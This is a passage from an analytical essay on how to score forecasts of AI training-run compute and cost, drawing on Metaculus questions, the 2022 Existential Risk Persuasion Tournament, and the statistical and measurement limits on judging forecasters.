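Ben scored badly because he was nearly sure that the record would be between 10^28 and 3×10^28, and it was not. If it had been 2×10^28, Ben would have scored 0.004 and Ann would still have scored 0.15.

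The full score replaces the average with an integral:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − H(x))² dx.

F(x) is the forecast chance that the amount is at most x, and H(x) is 0 below the outcome and 1 from the outcome upwards. For training compute, x should be measured in powers of ten, since otherwise errors at the largest values outweigh the rest. On that scale, a single-value forecast of 10^28 scores 1 if the outcome is 10^27, because the two are one power of ten apart.

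Metaculus instead uses scores based on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to values near the outcome. These scores penalize a confident miss even more heavily.

### Scoring a date that hasn't arrived

No public estimate of a training run's compute has reached 10^27 FLOP, so nobody can yet say how many months early or late a forecast for that threshold was. But part of the forecast can already be scored by treating each deadline that has passed without a crossing as a yes-or-no question with the answer No.

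The plain trend extrapolation from July 2025 gave a 95% chance of a crossing by January 2026, which scores 0.90. The version that allowed for scatter and a slowdown gave 16%, which scores 0.03. For a crossing by July 2026, the first forecast gave nearly 100%, which scores about 1, and the second gave 52%, which scores 0.27. This comparison makes the second version look better than it should, because its adjustments are easier to choose in hindsight.

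The CRPS to date, which adds up the squared chance over the time since July 2025, is about 12 months for the plain extrapolation and three for the adjusted one. Both totals will keep rising until a run crosses the threshold. They also depend on the public estimates, and are too high if Anthropic's Mythos 5 was above 10^27.

Scoring only the thresholds that developers have already crossed biases the results. Such a review would include 10^26, which trend extrapolation predicted eight months too early, but leave out 10^27, which developers have not yet crossed even though the same method's predicted date passed about a year ago.

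### The resolved questions on Metaculus

The table lists three Metaculus questions about the largest training runs. The outcomes in the first two rows are Metaculus's resolutions. The other outcomes are Epoch AI's current estimates for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Grok 4, which had the largest training runs as of the end of 2023 and 2025, respectively.

| Question | Median forecast (quartiles) | Outcome | Where the outcome fell | Forecasters |
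|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum compute, first date | 1.5×10^24 FLOP (6.7×10^23 to 3.2×10^24) | 1.2×10^24 | 42nd percentile | 43 |
| Most expensive run, 2023 | $128 million ($60 million to $214 million) | $178 million | About the 65th percentile | 17 |
| Highest compute by end of 2023, professionals | 6.5×10^24 FLOP | 5.0×10^25 | 7.7 times the median | At least 10 |
| The same, public | 1.3×10^25 FLOP | 5.0×10^25 | 3.8 times the median | Up to 93 |
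| Highest compute by end of 2025, professionals | 2.9×10^25 FLOP | 5×10^26 | 17 times the median | At least 10 |
| The same, public | 6.6×10^25 FLOP | 5×10^26 | 7.6 times the median | Up to 93 |

The first two forecasts were good. Both outcomes fell between the quartiles, and Metaculus gave the crowd a positive "baseline" score on each, which means the crowd beat a forecaster who treated every value on the scale as equally likely. But neither question looked far ahead. The cost question opened in June 2023, three months after GPT-4 came out, and asked about a year that was already half over. The maximum compute question opened in January 2021. Its first outcome matches the estimate for Megatron-Turing NLG, which Microsoft and Nvidia announced that October, so the first date it asked about was probably around the start of 2022.

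For a second date, Metaculus resolved the maximum training compute as 31,700 petaFLOP/s-days, or 2.7×10^24 FLOP. That date must have been before GPT-4's release in March 2023, because GPT-4's training compute is estimated to be eight times higher. But OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in about August 2022. If the date was after that, the official answer was too low by a factor of eight, and a forecaster who predicted the true value would have received a bad score.

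The forecasts for the end of 2023 and 2025 come from Metaculus' *What will be the highest estimated computation (in FLOP) used* (2022), part of a tournament that Metaculus ran with Our World in Data. According to Metaculus' *Forecasting Our World in Data*, the tournament's professional forecasters came from the top 2% of the site's forecasters and had to have forecast at least 75 questions that had since resolved. In the public version, an average of 19 people forecast each question. The public figures give more weight to people with good track records, while the professional figures are unweighted medians.

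These forecasts were much too low. The professionals' median for the end of 2023 was less than a third of the compute OpenAI had already used for GPT-4 when the question opened in October 2022. They could hardly have known that, since OpenAI hadn't announced the model. A good part of the error came from everyone extrapolating from an out-of-date record.

The rest of the error came from the growth rate. From a record of 2.7×10^24 FLOP in late 2022, the professionals' median for 2025 implies growth of about 2.2x a year, and the public's implies 2.9x. The record actually grew 5.7x a year. The professionals' rate is close to the ten-month doubling time that Sevilla and colleagues had found for very large models earlier in 2022. If they had used the faster doubling time from the same study, 5.7 months, their median would have been 2.2×10^26, which is less than half the outcome but much closer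 than their actual median of 2.9×10^25. The public, though less experienced, came closer than the professionals by about a factor of two in each year.

A Metaculus page may show some later results. It has 5×10^26 next to the highest-compute question and 734 next to the cost question, but neither number is labeled. The first equals Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, so it could be the result for 2025, but both numbers could also be current forecasts.

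On Metaculus, the medians for three more years of the cost question are $379 million, $873 million and at least $1 billion. The scale stops at $1 billion, so if a run costs $3 billion, a forecaster who expected $1.1 billion and one who expected $5 billion will look equally right.

The last date for maximum compute, probably the end of 2030, is four years away, but the crowd's forecast for it can already be partly judged. The median is 6×10^27 FLOP and the quartiles are about 6×10^26 and 9.5×10^28, so the crowd gave a 25% chance that the record would be below 6×10^26 at that date. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about 50% above that figure. Unless the estimate is too high, a quarter of the crowd's probability is on outcomes that can no longer happen. Forecasting closed in March 2025, so nobody can update the forecast.

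### The 2022 tournament on spending

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who had strong records in earlier tournaments, and 89 experts in AI, other risks and related fields. One question was how much the developer of the largest AI experiment would spend on compute by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

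Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median for 2024 was $35 million and the experts' was $60 million. The medians of the superforecasters' 5th and 95th percentiles were $10 million and $70 million.

The institute's summary of the tournament's results gives no outcome for this question, but the Metaculus ruling provides a minimum. If the most expensive run of 2023 cost $178 million, the most expensive run up to the end of 2024 cost at least that much. The $178 million figure is five times the superforecasters' median, three times the experts', and two and a half times the top of the superforecasters' 90% range. The two questions may count costs a little differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Even GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training while the tournament was still running, had probably cost more than the superforecasters' median.

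Hadshar quotes the reasons the teams wrote for their forecasts. One team noted that the cost of training had stayed at around $10 million for several years. Others pointed to spending cuts at Meta and Google, or expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to offset any growth in model size. A popular argument concerned Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from early 2022 whose developers had shown that language models needed much more text than people had thought. One team concluded that there would not be enough text and that "GPT-4 will likely not be significantly larger than Chinchilla", but GPT-4 took about 36 times as much compute as Chinchilla.

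Some forecasters argued that spending would be higher because rich companies were competing to sell AI products, but they failed to persuade the others. The experts' forecasts started much higher than the superforecasters' and fell after the groups discussed the question, while the superforecasters' rose only a little. The tournament was designed around persuasion, and it moved the experts, who had started closer to the right answer, away from it.

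The longer-range forecasts look no better. Hadshar calculates that the superforecasters' answers for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending would grow by 6% to 11% a year, while the experts' answers imply 6% to 20%. Between GPT-4 and Astra, the record cost of a training run roughly doubled each year. Forecasters at the low end expected the largest experiment of 2030 to cost less than $110 million, a figure developers had passed by the end of 2023.

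By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises how participants did on these:

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
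| Score reached on QuALITY, reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and superforecasters underestimated it more. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

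Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of many forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but still not clearly better than continuing the trend. The institute points out that the rules had an advantage because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. Training costs rise quickly, but continuing the trend would have helped with those forecasts too. Cottier and colleagues' growth rate of 2.4x a year, starting from as little as $10 million in 2022, gives about $58 million for 2024, which is still too low but is above the superforecasters' median and about equal to the experts'.

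### Compute errors and capability errors

Until 2025, forecasts of compute and capabilities were mostly too low. Forecasters in 2022 underestimated both the size of future training runs and the benchmark scores of the resulting models. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the same participants had been too optimistic about climate technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain their low forecasts for AI. Their median forecasts for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity were $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram, but the actual price was $7.50.

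An older tournament seems to contradict this. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed 69 resolved questions from a set that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019, and found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated progress on compute. But "compute" there meant measures such as chip performance per dollar and the total power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. Prieto notes that scientists mostly use those supercomputers for simulations, and that some of the machines have no GPUs.

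The later tournament with Our World in Data showed the same split between hardware and training-run forecasts. Its professional forecasters expected the fastest supercomputer of 2025 to be more than twice as fast as it was, while their median forecast for the largest training run was 17 times too low. They expected machines to improve but underestimated how many chips companies would buy for a single model. A good record on hardware questions is therefore weak evidence of skill at forecasting training runs.

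Prieto also tested calibration across all 69 questions by checking whether the outcomes were spread evenly over the forecast percentiles. The outcomes were consistent with an even spread, but the errors on benchmarks and compute had cancelled out, which hid a bias in each group. About 70% of the forecasts scored better than a uniform distribution over the allowed range. When the median forecast was too high, the outcome was more likely to be below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th, so the lower ends of the ranges were too close to the median.

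Since mid-2025, public estimates have shown no training runs as large as trend extrapolation and AI 2027 predicted, while capabilities have continued to exceed most forecasts. Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions about AI in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

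Todd compares forecasts with outcomes for benchmarks, revenue, mathematics and the economy, but not for the size of training runs. He also scores his own forecasts. In August 2025 he expected models to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies had $100 billion by July.

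Some forecasts of capabilities were close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts with the scores at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. These forecasts looked only about a year ahead, and people found longer-range forecasts harder.

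AI 2027 contains both errors. Todd notes that its leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. The scenario's forecast for the size of the largest training run finished by early 2026 was eight times the highest public estimate.

The shift from bigger pretraining runs to reasoning methods probably accounts for much of this. Measurement could also account for some of it, because benchmark scores are public within days, whereas an unannounced run doesn't change the compute record. Either way, someone who underestimated AI's abilities in 2025 shouldn't correct for it by forecasting an earlier date for the next compute threshold. Doing so would have made a July 2025 forecast for 10^27 FLOP worse.

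### How many results it takes

Suppose a forecaster has given 80% to each of ten independent questions. If the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, eight should resolve Yes on average, but the standard error of the observed share is

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 10) = 0.13,

or 13 percentage points. Six or fewer will resolve Yes about 12% of the time. An overconfident forecaster, whose 80% events really happen 60% of the time, will still get eight or more with a probability of 17%. Ten questions can't reliably separate the two. Reducing the standard error to four points takes 100 questions, and nobody has settled anything like 100 questions about the dates or sizes of record runs.

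The questions that do exist are also far from independent. GPT-4 affected the answers on maximum compute, the cost of runs and the XPT's spending question. Today, a 7% increase in Epoch's figure for Astra would change the answer to every open question about whether a published 2026 model reached 10^27. If each pair of n questions has a correlation of r, they carry about as much information as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

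independent ones. With ten questions and a correlation of 0.5, that is fewer than two, and the standard error rises from 13 to 30 points. The six rows on Metaculus forecasts have the same problem. Four of them come from a single question that many of the same people answered within a few months, so they are closer to one bad result than to four.

Annulled questions drop out of the record. Metaculus, for example, annulled a question on the US government and 10^26 FLOP when forecasters had it at 90%. Unless annulments are random, they can distort measured calibration. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to 20 questions, 16 of them come true, and the site annuls two of the other four. The record then shows 16 out of 18, or 89%, and a calibrated forecaster looks underconfident.

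Scoring too early has a similar effect. RAND's question, for example, can resolve Yes early but not No. If a researcher scored many such questions halfway through, nearly all the resolved ones would have resolved Yes, and bold forecasters would look better than they are. The same caution applies to the XPT, where over three-quarters of the questions had no outcome by mid-2025.

### The limit set by measurement

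Even a forecaster with perfect knowledge of a training run can get a poor score, because the question is resolved by an outsider's estimate of the run's compute. Suppose someone at OpenAI knows that a model took exactly 10^27 FLOP and has to forecast whether Epoch's first estimate will be above or below that. If Epoch's errors are equally likely in either direction, the best possible forecast is 50%, and no forecaster can expect a Brier score below 0.25.

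The limit falls as the run's compute gets further from the threshold. The table gives the best expected score for someone who knows the true compute but not what Epoch's estimate will be. The scores are based on lognormal errors in Epoch's estimates, centred on the true compute, with the widths implied by Epoch's confidence ratings.

| True compute, as a multiple or fraction of the threshold | Best expected Brier score, Confident estimate | Likely estimate |
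|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 times, or 1/2 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| 3 times, or 1/3 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 10 times, or 1/10 | below 0.001 | 0.05 |

If a run's true compute is twice the threshold, a Confident estimate has an 85% chance of also landing above the threshold, so the best expected score is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.13. A Likely estimate has only a 69% chance. An ordinary forecaster, who also has to guess the true compute, will do worse.

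The limit applies only while the estimate is unknown. Once Epoch had entered 9.4×10^26 for Astra, anyone could see that it was below 10^27, and the remaining uncertainty was about revisions and other models. Forecasters who update their answers after such an entry can score very well by reading the database, so a test of foresight should use forecasts made before the estimate came out.

A raw Brier score is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows how hard the questions were. A forecaster who scores 0.20 on questions where others average 0.25 has done better than one who scores 0.10 where others average 0.05. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* describes a version of this adjustment for difficulty, which the institute uses to compare people and AI models that answered entirely different questions. Applying it to training runs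 would require a good number of forecasters on each question. The cost question for 2023 had 17, and several of the Manifold markets have fewer.
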